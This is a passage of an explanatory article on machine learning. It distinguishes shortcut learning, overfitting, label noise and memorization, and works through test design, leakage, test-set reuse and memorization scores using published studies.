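# Telling shortcut learning apart from overfitting, label noise and memorization

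## What overfitting, label noise, memorization and shortcuts are

Machine learning produces programs, called models, by fitting them to examples. In supervised classification, each example pairs an input, such as a photograph, with a label, such as "cow" or "camel", and the model learns to predict the label from the input. A finished model can give wrong answers for several reasons. It may have overfitted, or learned accidental patterns in its particular examples. Some of the examples may have had wrong labels, which is called label noise. The model may have memorized individual examples, or it may have learned a shortcut, which is a rule that works on data like the training data but fails elsewhere. Authors use these terms loosely and sometimes interchangeably, but they name different things, and a remedy for one may not fix another.

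Telling them apart takes three sets of data. The training set holds the examples the model learns from. A held-out test uses new examples from the same distribution, meaning that the same process generated and sampled them. In practice, a researcher randomly splits one collection and keeps part of it out of training. Papers also call this an i.i.d. test, for "independent and identically distributed". A shifted test, or out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) test, uses data that differ from the training data in a known way, such as pictures of cows at the beach when the model was trained on cows in pastures. The generalization gap is held-out error minus training error, and the shift gap is error on a shifted test minus held-out error.

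Standard training, also called empirical risk minimization, adjusts a model to minimize its average loss (a numerical penalty for bad predictions) over the training set. Modern neural networks are often overparameterized, meaning they are large enough to fit every training example, including any with wrong labels.

### Stars and moons

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In every training picture the star was at the top right or bottom left, and the moon at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but fell to random guessing when the researchers broke the link between position and shape. It had learned to use position instead of shape, and the training pictures gave it no way to determine which one mattered. The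 shortcut also depended on the network being fully connected, which let it treat each position in the picture differently. A convolutional network, which detects the same patterns at every position, could not have taken this shortcut.

Geirhos and colleagues use the example to sort decision rules, a decision rule being any relation between input and output that a model might implement. Many rules fail even on the training data. A rule that answers "star" whenever a picture contains a white pixel gets nowhere, because moons have white pixels too. Among the rules that solve the training data, some fail on a held-out test, and these are the overfitting rules. A list that stores every training picture with its label would be the extreme case. The rules that also solve the held-out test include both shortcuts, which fail on a shifted test, and the intended rule, which goes on working there. For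 stars and moons one would expect these results:

| Rule | Training set | Held-out test | Positions randomized | Sizes randomized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any white pixel means "star" | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Stored list of training pictures | works | fails | fails | fails |
| Position | works | works | fails | works |
| Number of white pixels | works | works | works | fails |
| Shape | works | works | works | works |

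Counting white pixels works in this dataset because the moons are smaller than the stars. A test that varies the size of the shapes would expose that rule, but one that only moves them around the picture would not. Good performance on one shifted test is therefore evidence only against the shortcuts that the test disrupts.

The scheme sorts whole rules and assumes the labels are correct. But a real network doesn't have to follow a single rule. It can use position to classify nearly every picture and memorize the few exceptions. So wrong labels and memorized examples need separate definitions.

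### The four terms

Overfitting means fitting the training examples with patterns that do not hold on new examples from the same distribution. It shows up as a generalization gap. Some authors use the word more broadly. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024), a study of how researchers talk about unwanted correlations, notes that people say a model has "overfit" when it relies on correlations that do not hold at test time. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) also uses the term when a model relies on irrelevant patterns in a biased dataset. In this broader sense a shortcut is a kind of overfitting, so a reader has to check whether the author means test data from the training distribution or from a different one.

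Label noise means wrong labels in the data. It exists before anyone trains a model and can also occur in the test set, where it lowers the score of a model that made no mistake. A model fits noise when it reproduces the wrong labels in its training set. For practical purposes, large networks can do this without limit. *SoK* (2023), a survey of work on memorisation, cites Zhang and colleagues' finding that even networks now considered small can perfectly fit large datasets with randomized labels.

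A model has memorized an example when it predicts that example's label correctly only because the example was in the training set. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) measures this by comparing the chance of a correct prediction when the example is in the training set with the chance when it is left out. Strictly, the definition applies to a training procedure and an example, because a single trained model is not enough to determine what the prediction would have been without that example in training.

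A model can fit a randomly wrong label only by memorizing it, because nothing else in the data points to that label. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) explicitly links label noise to memorization in this way. A memorized label is not necessarily wrong, since a correct but unusual example may also be impossible to predict without having seen it. Memorization can also be useful. The same paper cites a theoretical result that a classifier has to memorize some labels to get close to the lowest possible error when the data contain many rare kinds of example.

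Memorizing labels widens the generalization gap because the model gets training examples right that it would otherwise have missed, which helps explain why people treat memorization and overfitting as the same thing. *SoK* rejects this view outright, and language models provide good evidence that the two are different. For language models, memorization usually means reproducing passages of the training text. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) reviews findings that models do this without overfitting, and even after developers have removed duplicates from the text on a massive scale. It concludes that overfitting is sufficient but not necessary for memorization.

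A shortcut is a decision rule that does well on held-out tests but fails on shifted tests where the intended rule would succeed. The intended feature (also called the core or stable feature) is the property the designer wants the model to use, and the shortcut feature, or spurious feature, is the correlated property it uses instead. Other names for relying on a shortcut include "Clever Hans behaviour", after a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reading its questioners' faces.

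More than one of these terms can apply at once because they describe different kinds of things. Label noise is a property of a dataset, and you can look for it by checking labels, without training a model. Memorization is a relation between a model and one example. Overfitting concerns the gap between training and held-out scores. A shortcut is a rule, and calling a rule a shortcut requires both a test and some view of what the designer wanted.

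### Waterbirds

Much of the evidence on shortcuts comes from a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built to study them in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They took a collection of bird photographs that includes an outline of each bird, used the outlines to cut the birds out, and pasted them onto new backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The label is "waterbird" for seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, and "landbird" for all other species. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land. Bird type is the intended feature and the background is the shortcut feature.

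The two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. Groups where the shortcut feature agrees with the label are called majority groups, and the others, here waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, are called minority groups. The training set has 4,795 images, and the smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56. Those 56 are 5% of the waterbirds, so there are only about 1,100 waterbirds in total, and there must be about 180 landbirds on water. Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst, which would be zero for a model that used only the background.

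In the test set, Sagawa and colleagues split each type of bird evenly between the two backgrounds, because a test set as skewed as the training set would contain too few of the rare images to measure accuracy on them. A plain average over these images would not be a held-out score in the strict sense, so they weight each group's accuracy by the group's share of the training set to estimate what a true held-out test would show. They also balanced the validation set (the data on which developers choose a model's settings), but they warn that this is not typical. Validation data normally come from a random division of the training data and share its skew, which they expect would make tuning for worst-group accuracy harder and noisier.

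The same paper applies the scheme to two existing datasets. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the label is hair color and the shortcut feature is gender. Of the 162,770 training images, 1,387 show blond men. MultiNLI consists of pairs of sentences, and a model has to decide whether one follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. Negation words such as "never" and "nobody" are correlated with contradiction, and only 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs contain a negation word when one sentence follows from the other.

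A single network trained on Waterbirds could show all four failures. Suppose a few pelicans were mislabeled as landbirds. An overparameterized network might classify most pictures by their background, but memorize the pelicans' wrong labels and some of the 56 waterbirds on land, which the background rule gets wrong. It would then score better on the training set than on held-out birds, because the memorized answers would not carry over.

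### Who decides which rule is the intended one

Treating the background as irrelevant was a decision about the task. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* that a designer might instead want to sort birds by habitat. The background would then be relevant and the bird's own features spurious, even though the images were the same. They also distinguish correlations that exist in the world from those that sampling creates. Waterbirds do spend more time on water, but a photographer's signature that appeared only on waterbird pictures would be an accident of collection. Hardly anyone would defend a model that used the signature. There is more disagreement about models that use real-world correlations, because they will often be right.

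Bell and Wang reviewed 287 papers to find out why researchers call a correlation spurious. In 126 papers the reason was that the correlation does not generalize to other data, in 104 that it is irrelevant to the task, in 80 that relying on it does harm, and in 53 that a human would not use it; one paper could give several reasons. Only 12 used the definition from statistics, that a spurious correlation is one that is not causal. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data and more often reflects what the developer or user intended or expected. That seems right about the choice of task, but once a designer has stated the task and the conditions of use, a test can settle whether a given rule fails under them. In some cases all four of the common reasons apply. For example, Zech and colleagues trained a pneumonia detector on chest X-rays from three American hospitals,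 and it learned to recognize a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. The token is irrelevant to the disease, does not carry over to other hospitals as a cue, would not occur to a doctor as a sign of pneumonia, and could lead to wrong diagnoses.

The formal definitions differ along similar lines. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, find no agreed definition and list three in use: a feature that gives high accuracy on held-out data but fails under shift, a feature whose correlation with the label is not causal, and a feature that is brittle under small adversarial changes to the input. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* defines shortcuts by shift, as does *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), which splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. The spurious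 part must add information about the label beyond what the core part gives in training, but add none in deployment. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) uses a causal definition. It separates the factors that causally influence the label from all others, and shortcuts become possible when the two sets are statistically dependent in the training data. Bell and Wang give an example on which the definitions by shift and by cause disagree. The moon's phase drives both the tides and the brightness of the night, so a model that predicts tides from moonlight uses a non-causal correlation that is likely to keep holding. Ye and colleagues define a spurious attribute as one that is non-predictive of the label and occurs with more than one class. Steinmann and colleagues object that a spurious correlation can be perfect in the data, as the one between position and label was in the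 pictures of stars and moons.

Li and colleagues define a shortcut by comparing two features. One feature is a shortcut relative to another if, on pairs of examples where the two conflict, the model's errors follow the first more closely than the second. They prove that, wherever a fully correct core feature exists, any classifier whose accuracy is strictly between zero and one has some shortcut relative to that feature. This definition is too broad for diagnosis, because it covers a model that errs because of noisy labels or too little data as well as one that relies on the background. The definition by shift is narrower, and a researcher can apply it with only a second test set, provided that someone has first specified the intended rule and the changes under which it should hold.

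## Why a shortcut passes a held-out test and an overfitted rule does not

A model's error on a shifted test is the sum of three quantities:

error on the shifted test = training error + generalization gap + shift gap

This is true by definition, because the training and held-out errors cancel in the sum. The sum is useful because overfitting and shortcuts affect different terms. Overfitting widens the generalization gap, because accidental patterns in the training data do not recur in new examples. A shortcut depends on a real correlation in the distribution, which new samples from that distribution also contain. The generalization gap can therefore be zero, with the damage appearing only in the shift gap.

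More data from the same source will reduce overfitting but not shortcut learning. An accidental pattern is less likely to hold across 100,000 examples than across 1,000. But if 95% of the cows in a photo collection stand on grass, a sample ten times as large will still show about 95% on grass. Geirhos and colleagues report that systematic biases persist even in very large and varied datasets, which usually contain many opportunities for shortcuts.

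### A worked example

Suppose a task has two equally common classes, and some cue in the input, such as the background of a photograph, agrees with the label 95% of the time. Consider three rules. One reads only the cue. Another is a lookup table that stores every training example with its label and guesses at random on anything new. The last uses the intended feature, which is right 92% of the time regardless of the cue (perhaps because some of the photographs are blurry). Their accuracies, in percent, would be:

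| Rule | Training set | Held-out test | Cue randomized | Cue reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue only | 95 | 95 | 50 | 5 |
| Lookup table | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Intended feature | 92 | 92 | 92 | 92 |

The cue agrees with the label half the time in the randomized test and 5% of the time in the reversed test. The cue rule's 95% error on the reversed test consists of 5 points of training error, no generalization gap and a 90-point shift gap. The lookup table's 50% error is entirely generalization gap.

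The lookup table and the cue rule both score 50% when the cue is random, so that test can't distinguish them, but the held-out test can. The reversed test also helps, because a rule that guesses on new inputs stays near 50%, while a score far below 50% means the model is relying on a feature that now predicts the wrong label. The cue rule scores three points higher than the intended rule on held-out data, so a developer who keeps the model with the best held-out score will choose the shortcut.

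Real networks can show gaps nearly this large. In *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data*, Hu, Sang and colleagues (2021) used 9,600 CelebA portraits, with gender as the label and hair color as the irrelevant feature (the reverse of Sagawa and colleagues' setup). They trained six standard image networks, which averaged 99.13% on held-out portraits. When they changed which hair colors went with which gender, the average fell to 28.34%, well below guessing. On Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in colored ink, the same kind of change lowered the accuracy of five networks from 97.64% to 0.28%. A milder shift on the portraits, in which the training set had only some hair colors and the test set had the others, lowered accuracy from 97.85% to 87.81%. The size of a shift gap depends on the shift as well as on the model, so a single number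 for "robustness" doesn't mean much without a description of the test.

### How much a held-out score guarantees

A held-out score is an estimate whose standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, for a rule with true accuracy p and n independent test examples. At 95% accuracy and 1,000 examples, this is about 0.7 points, so the measured score will usually fall within about 1.4 points of the true one. In the worked example, if the two rules make their mistakes independently, the cue rule will beat the intended rule on more than 99% of test sets of this size, and a larger test would not remove its lead.

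By Hoeffding's inequality, for a fixed rule and n independent examples from the distribution, the probability that the test error differs from the true error by t or more is at most 2·exp(−2nt²), whatever the value of p. With 95% confidence, the true error is therefore within 4.3 percentage points of the test error for 1,000 examples and within 1.4 points for 10,000.

"Fixed" means that nobody used the test examples to choose the rule. Training error doesn't meet this condition, because training picks the rule by how well it does on those same examples. A lookup table has zero training error whatever the truth is, and held-out examples expose it because they had no part in choosing it. The test examples must also come from the distribution you are interested in. The inequality applies equally to the cue rule's 95% and the intended rule's 92%. Both figures are correct for the original distribution,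 but the inequality implies nothing about a distribution in which the cue behaves differently.

Developers usually compare many models on one validation set, so a guarantee has to cover all of them at once. Kawaguchi, Kaelbling and Bengio (2017), in *Generalization in Deep Learning*, prove a bound on the gap between true and validation error that grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate models. With 10,000 validation examples and a trillion candidates, there is at least a 90% chance that no candidate's true error exceeds its validation error by more than 6.94 percentage points. If the errors vary much less than in the worst case, this figure drops to 0.49 points. The bound does not depend on model size, so it applies even to networks that could memorize random labels. If the search depends on the validation scores, however, the count must include every model the search could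 have reached, not just those the developer tried.

### When many rules tie

In the worked example, the cue rule is more accurate than the intended rule on held-out data. In other cases the two rules are equally accurate, and the held-out score gives no reason to prefer either. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it could return many different models with about the same held-out performance. Which model it returns depends on arbitrary choices, such as the random seed that sets a network's initial weights.

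One of their examples uses a simple epidemic model instead of a neural network. In this model, β is the rate of transmission and D is the average time for which a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D, so the early data determine that difference but not β and D separately. Two pairs of values with the same β − 1/D can therefore fit the observed cases equally well and predict peaks that are orders of magnitude apart. The researchers simulated the data from the same model they fitted, so a wrong model does not explain the different predictions, and neither does fitting noise.

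They then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, changing only the random seed. The copies averaged 75.9% on the ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. The ordinary score was a poor predictor of which copies would do best on corrupted images, since the confidence intervals for every such correlation included zero. Thirty copies of a larger network, first trained on a much bigger image collection, showed the same pattern, with a standard deviation of 0.09 points on ordinary images and 1.9 points on images with altered contrast.

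Models with similar scores on a standard test can also differ greatly in how much they rely on socially important shortcuts, such as gender. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT, a language model, to rate how similar two sentences are. On the standard test, the versions' correlation with human ratings ranged only from 0.87 to 0.90. The researchers then compared how strongly each version associated professions with women with the actual share of women in those professions in the United States. That correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the version.

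D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, in which the best model on the training distribution has to use the spurious feature. Winkler and colleagues had found an example in a skin-lesion classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous. The marks may reflect information that is not otherwise in the image, so a model that ignored them would do worse on held-out data. The worked example is structural too, because using the cue raises accuracy by three points. If the intended feature were also 95% accurate, the example would be underspecified. The pictures of stars and moons are an even clearer case of underspecification, since position, size and shape each classify the training set perfectly.

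You can tell the two situations apart by retraining the same model with several seeds and running each copy on the shifted test. If all the copies fail by about the same amount, the data or the model's design probably favors the shortcut. If they score about the same on the held-out test but vary widely on the shifted one, the task is underspecified in that respect, and some of the copies may already be acceptable. Small differences between copies are weaker evidence than large ones, because changing seeds explores only a few of the models the pipeline could return. D'Amour and colleagues call their procedure conservative for this reason. Scores on a small shifted test also vary by chance, so the variation should be compared with sampling error. In a test of skin-condition classifiers, they found that most of the variation between skin types could be sampling noise, and only one type showed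 differences that looked systematic.

The same ambiguity appears in genetics. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure from British genetic data, each using different variants from groups of highly correlated ones. All of them did about equally well on held-out British data, but their performance varied much more on people outside that population. The rank correlation between performance on the two groups was only 0.135.

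### Correlation, adoption and failure

A cue can predict the label in the training data without the model using it, and a model that uses the cue does not necessarily fail. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (Li, 2026) proves that a predictive cue, a model's use of it and the model's failure are three separate conditions in a very small setting. The input is two binary features, an intended one and a cue, and the model is a linear classifier with a penalty on large weights. Li measures each feature's correlation with the label on a scale where agreement 50% of the time is 0 and agreement 100% of the time is 1. In the worked example, the cue agrees with the label 95% of the time, which gives a correlation of 0.90, and the intended feature agrees 92% of the time, which gives 0.84.

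If the intended feature is always right, any positive correlation between the cue and the label in training still gives the cue some weight. The weight on the intended feature stays larger, so the classifier makes no mistakes on any test, even one with the cue reversed. Reversing the cue does reduce the classifier's margin, which is how far its scores lie on the correct side of the decision boundary. Weight on the cue therefore shows that the model learned to use the cue, but not that the model will misclassify anything.

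The model adopts the shortcut only when the intended feature is unreliable and the cue has a higher correlation in training. In this setting, it follows the cue whenever the two disagree. In the worked example, the cue's correlation is 0.90 and the intended feature's is 0.84, so the classifier would behave exactly like the cue-only rule. This also follows from ordinary probability, since the best guess when two independent pieces of evidence conflict is to go with the stronger one.

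Whether a shortcut fails depends on the test data. Here, the shortcut does worse than the intended rule only if the cue agrees with the label less than 92% of the time at test, which corresponds to a correlation below 0.84. At 93% agreement, the shortcut is still slightly better. With a random cue it is 42 points worse, and with a reversed cue 87 points worse, as in the table. Li's simulations use a cue that is right 90% of the time in training and an intended feature that is right 77.5% of the time. A model that follows the cue has a 65% error when the cue is right 35% of the time in testing. The same model has a 15% error when the cue is right 85% of the time, which is lower than the intended feature's 22.5%.

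A bound in the same paper shows that more data from the same source make the choice of the shortcut more certain. Suppose the learner picks whichever of the two rules does better on n training examples. The probability that it picks the cue rule is at least 1 − exp(−nΔ²/8), where Δ is the difference between the two correlations. In the worked example, Δ is 0.06, so this lower bound is about 36% for 1,000 examples and about 99% for 10,000.

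Li is careful not to claim much about large networks. The inputs are binary, the features make their errors independently, and the simulations only check the theorems. The separation is still useful in diagnosis, because a correlation in the training data, which people often cite as proof of a shortcut, is evidence only that one is available. A test on the model is needed to show that it uses the shortcut, and judging whether the shortcut does harm requires some knowledge of how the cue will behave in use.

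### Leakage between the training set and the test

A held-out test can detect overfitting only if the held-out examples are really new. Suppose 30% of them are duplicates of training examples. The lookup table then gets all of those right and guesses on the others, for a score of 65% where it should get 50%. With 90% duplicates it would score 95%, as high as the cue rule. This is called leakage, and it hides the generalization gap by moving part of the training set into the test. Exact copies are fairly easy to find. Near-copies, such as neighboring frames of one video, are harder to find and can have nearly the same effect. (A related problem arises when test questions appear in a language model's training text.)

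Medical data often leak between training and test sets because both contain images of the same patients. This can happen when a hospital has several X-rays of each patient and a researcher splits the images at random. A network could then learn to recognize a patient's bones or implants and recall the diagnosis, so it would score well on the held-out test but be useless for anyone new. Putting all of a patient's images on the same side of the split prevents this leak. Whether the network's rule counts as overfitted depends on what a "new example" is, because the rule works on new images of the same patients and fails on new patients. If the purpose is to diagnose new patients, the split by patient is the proper held-out test, and the large gap that appears there is an ordinary generalization gap.

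Grouped data also make a test smaller than it looks, because the formulas for sampling error assume independent examples. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) describes a competition to make predictions from recordings of brain activity. It was held on Kaggle, which scores each entry on a public part of the test set for a running leaderboard, and on a private part whose scores it reveals at the end. The test set had 4,058 recordings from only seven people, and the organizers had assigned them to the public and private parts by person. The two scores diverged. A random split of the recordings would probably have hidden this, since both parts would have contained recordings from every person.

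If you suspect leakage, you can search for close matches between the training and test sets, then compare accuracy on test examples with and without a match. You can also redo the split by patient, hospital visit or document and retrain. A lower held-out score then suggests that the original score rested partly on recognition. A model that reads a hospital's metal token on its X-rays would still pass this check if images from that hospital were on both sides of the split, because the token is common to all of the hospital's patients. Detecting that shortcut requires splitting by hospital, which turns the held-out test into a shifted test.

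### Repeated use of one test set

Even a clean test set can become less reliable with repeated use. If a developer tries 100 models that all have a true accuracy of 95%, and their errors on 1,000 test examples are independent, the best of them will score about 96.7% by luck. The problem gets worse when the developer uses earlier scores to design later models. Someone could submit many sets of random guesses on a two-class test, keep the ones that scored above 50%, and take a majority vote among them. The vote would do well on that test set but score 50% on new data. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* calls this adaptive overfitting. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that repeated use voids the statistical guarantee because a model created with knowledge of earlier test results is no longer independent of the test data. Ideally, it says, the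 test set stays in a "vault" until the end of the analysis.

Machine learning researchers have not followed that advice. For about a decade they tuned image classifiers against the same public test images, and many suspected the reported progress was partly an artifact. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller image collection, using the same sources and following the original procedures as closely as they could. Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. With 10,000 new ImageNet images, sampling error could account for about one point of that drop.

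The pattern of the drops did not fit adaptive overfitting, though. Later models had been through more rounds of tuning against the old test images, so they should have lost the most accuracy, but they lost less than earlier models. Each additional point of accuracy on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test, and the ranking of models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why reuse did so little harm. Researchers may interact with the test set in a limited way that protects it, or the usual training methods may produce models too similar to one another for selection to exploit chance differences. They also acknowledge that the ranking would look the same if reuse had inflated every model's score by the same amount, and that ruling this out would take a fresh test set from exactly the original distribution.

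Kaggle usually divides its test sets at random into public and private parts, so comparing scores on the two can help reveal adaptive overfitting. Roelofs and colleagues made this comparison for 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They found little sign of adaptive overfitting, even in a competition with over 35,000 submissions. The top entries' public and private scores sometimes differed by more than chance would explain, but typically by less than one percentage point of accuracy. Most of the competitions with large differences had either very small test sets or public and private parts that the organizers had not divided at random. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum of 10,000 test examples to protect against adaptive overfitting.

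Later work has mostly accepted these findings. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), which proposes its own estimate of how far models have overfitted a test set, cites the Kaggle study as showing little evidence of substantial overfitting. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) says that its authors were "deeply surprised" by the results, and treats them as evidence that reuse of the standard benchmarks had not been a serious problem in practice. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) studies a single developer's automated search for good training settings, guided by the validation score. It finds at least some harm from over-searching in about 40% of runs. So despite the reassuring results from public benchmarks, a developer still needs a separate final test, especially when the validation set is small.

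### A shift gap without a known shortcut

If reuse did not cause the drop on the new ImageNet images, the likely cause was some difference between the old and new images. Recht and colleagues found one candidate in how they had selected the pictures. They had asked online workers which images showed a given object and recorded what fraction chose each image. They then used these fractions to build three test sets from the same pool of correctly labeled pictures, and this apparently minor step in cleaning the data moved average accuracy by about 14 points. Accuracy fell by 11.8 points on the set designed to match the original workers' choices and by 3.2 points on a set that required at least 70% agreement, but it rose by 2.1 points on the images that workers chose most often.

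Those drops are shift gaps, but nobody identified a particular cue that the models were relying on. The new pictures may just have been harder. Recht and colleagues describe a simple model in which a classifier's chance of answering correctly depends on the difference between its skill and the image's difficulty. In this model, harder images lower every classifier's accuracy but keep the ranking the same, which matches what they observed. They offer the model only as a possible explanation.

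Changing the relation between a cue and the label can change how models rank. When Hu and colleagues changed which hair colors went with which gender, the classifier with the lowest held-out score of the six, 98.70%, came second on the shifted test, and the one with the highest, 99.80%, came second to last. The held-out scores were so close that their order may have been partly luck. Even so, a changed ranking suggests that the models differ in how much they rely on the feature that changed, whereas a test that had only become harder would be expected to lower all their scores by similar amounts. The ranking is only a hint, because models that all rely equally on a shortcut would also drop together.

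## Measuring memorization and telling it from fitted label noise

Real networks can behave like the lookup table in the worked example, so a high training score is very weak evidence of what a network has learned. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) by training standard image classifiers on random labels.

### Training on random labels

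"Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization" (Zhang et al., 2017) trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet after giving every training image a random class. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in ten classes, and ImageNet has 1.28 million in 1,000 classes. The networks, training algorithm and settings were the same as for the true labels. With random labels, a network could lower its training error only by memorizing.

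The researchers also switched regularization on and off. Regularization is any change to training meant to discourage overfitting. They used weight decay (a penalty on large weights), dropout (disabling random parts of the network at each training step) and data augmentation (training on randomly cropped or recolored copies of the images). Some of their results, in percent correct, were:

| Network and data | Labels | Regularization | Training set | Test set |
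|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | true | augmentation, weight decay | 100.0 | 89.05 |
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | true | none | 100.0 | 85.75 |
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | random | none | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | true | augmentation, dropout, weight decay | 92.18 | 77.84 |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | true | none | 99.53 | 59.80 |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | random | none | 95.20 | 0.11 |
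| Inception V3, ImageNet | random | dropout, weight decay | 91.18 | 0.09 |

The small network reached 100% training accuracy with both true and random labels, but it classified 86% of new images correctly after training on true labels and only 10%, the rate expected from guessing, after training on random ones. Fitting the random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the true ones. The networks could also fit images made of random pixels.

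These results were a problem for theories that explain good held-out scores by a network's limited capacity to fit arbitrary data, because the network had the same capacity in both cases. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples with d input values each. For CIFAR-10 images cropped to 28 by 28 pixels, with three color values per pixel, that is about 102,000 weights, while the small Inception network has 1.6 million.

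Removing regularization lowered test scores by about 3 points on CIFAR-10 and 18 on ImageNet, where augmentation alone recovered most of the loss. But the unregularized networks still did far better than guessing on new images, and dropout and weight decay did not prevent Inception V3 from fitting 91% of a million random labels. One exception was AlexNet, which could not fit the random CIFAR-10 labels with weight decay turned on. Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularization is neither necessary nor sufficient for a small generalization gap.

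They also randomized only part of the labels. The networks still fitted every training label, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels until it reached the 90% expected from guessing. At intermediate levels, the same network fitted the noise and used the real signal that remained.

### What networks learn first

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, asked whether networks fit real data the same way they fit noise. They trained 100 copies of a network on the handwritten digits of MNIST for one pass through the data. Many of the real images were classified correctly by nearly all the copies or by nearly none, so some images were reliably easier than others. When random noise replaced the images, all the examples were about equally hard, as one would expect if the network had to learn each one separately.

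They then randomized between 20% and 80% of the labels and tracked the networks through training. Accuracy on clean validation data peaked before the networks had fitted most of the training set, then declined as they fitted the wrong labels. The networks had learned the shared patterns first, which is the usual justification for early stopping, or ending training when the validation score stops improving.

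Arpit and colleagues also qualified the earlier result on regularization by showing that well-tuned dropout greatly reduced a network's ability to fit random labels, with little loss of accuracy on real data. They describe dropout mainly as slowing memorization, which is compatible with Inception V3 eventually fitting most random labels despite dropout.

Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, propose an explanation for this order. Gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, changes a network's weights in the direction that most reduces the average loss. When the same change reduces the loss on many examples, their contributions add up and the weights change quickly. A change that helps only one example makes up only a small share of each update.

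Their illustration is a linear model with four training examples. Each example has its own feature that is zero in the others, and all four share a feature that always agrees with the label. The shared feature's weight receives four times the update of each individual weight. Starting from zero weights, training ends with a weight of 0.8 on the shared feature and 0.2 on each individual feature. A fifth example, whose own feature never appeared in training, gets an output of 0.8 with the correct sign, where 1 would be perfect. Without the shared feature, the model fits each of the four examples through its own feature, and its output on the fifth is zero.

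Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found the reverse order in two-layer networks trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. They trained on half of the 12,769 possible pairs and replaced a fraction of the answers with wrong ones. Early in training, accuracy on the wrong answers rose faster than accuracy on the correct ones. The difference was not large, but it appeared with every optimizer they tried and was clearer when fewer answers were wrong.

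Remainder arithmetic is an unusual task because networks often memorize the training pairs long before they find the rule. But that cannot be the full explanation, since Liu and Lu report the same early order on MNIST. They link it to full-batch training, where every update uses the whole training set, and suggest that a wrongly labeled example can produce a larger training signal than a clean one. Arpit and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent, which normally updates the weights after each small batch. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that examples a network fits late in ordinary small-batch training have wrong labels, but this may not hold under other training methods.

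### The memorization score

The order of learning is at best indirect evidence about a single example. Feldman's definition of memorization gives each example a score of its own. For a training procedure A, a training set S and its i-th example, with input x and label y, the score in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* is:

mem(A, S, i) = Pr[model trained on S predicts y for x] − Pr[model trained on S without example i predicts y for x]

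The probabilities are over the randomness of training, such as the initial weights. Suppose we train 100 networks on the full Waterbirds training set, and another 100 without each of three chosen images. The counts might be:

| Training image | Training label | Predicted with the image in training | Predicted with it left out | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | correct | 99 of 100 | 98 of 100 | 0.01 |
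| Waterbird on land | correct | 96 of 100 | 31 of 100 | 0.65 |
| Pelican on water, labeled "landbird" | wrong | 94 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 0.91 |

The networks would have classified the landbird correctly without training on it, so they did not memorize its label. They memorized the labels of the other two, although only one of those labels is wrong.

The score's average over the examples in a training set, and over possible training sets, equals the expected generalization gap. Zhang and colleagues' small network had 100% training accuracy and 9.78% test accuracy on random labels, so its average score must have been about 0.90. A network with a gap of 20 points has an average score of 0.20, but the gap alone is not enough to tell whether it memorized a fifth of the examples completely or all of them slightly.

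#### Estimating the score

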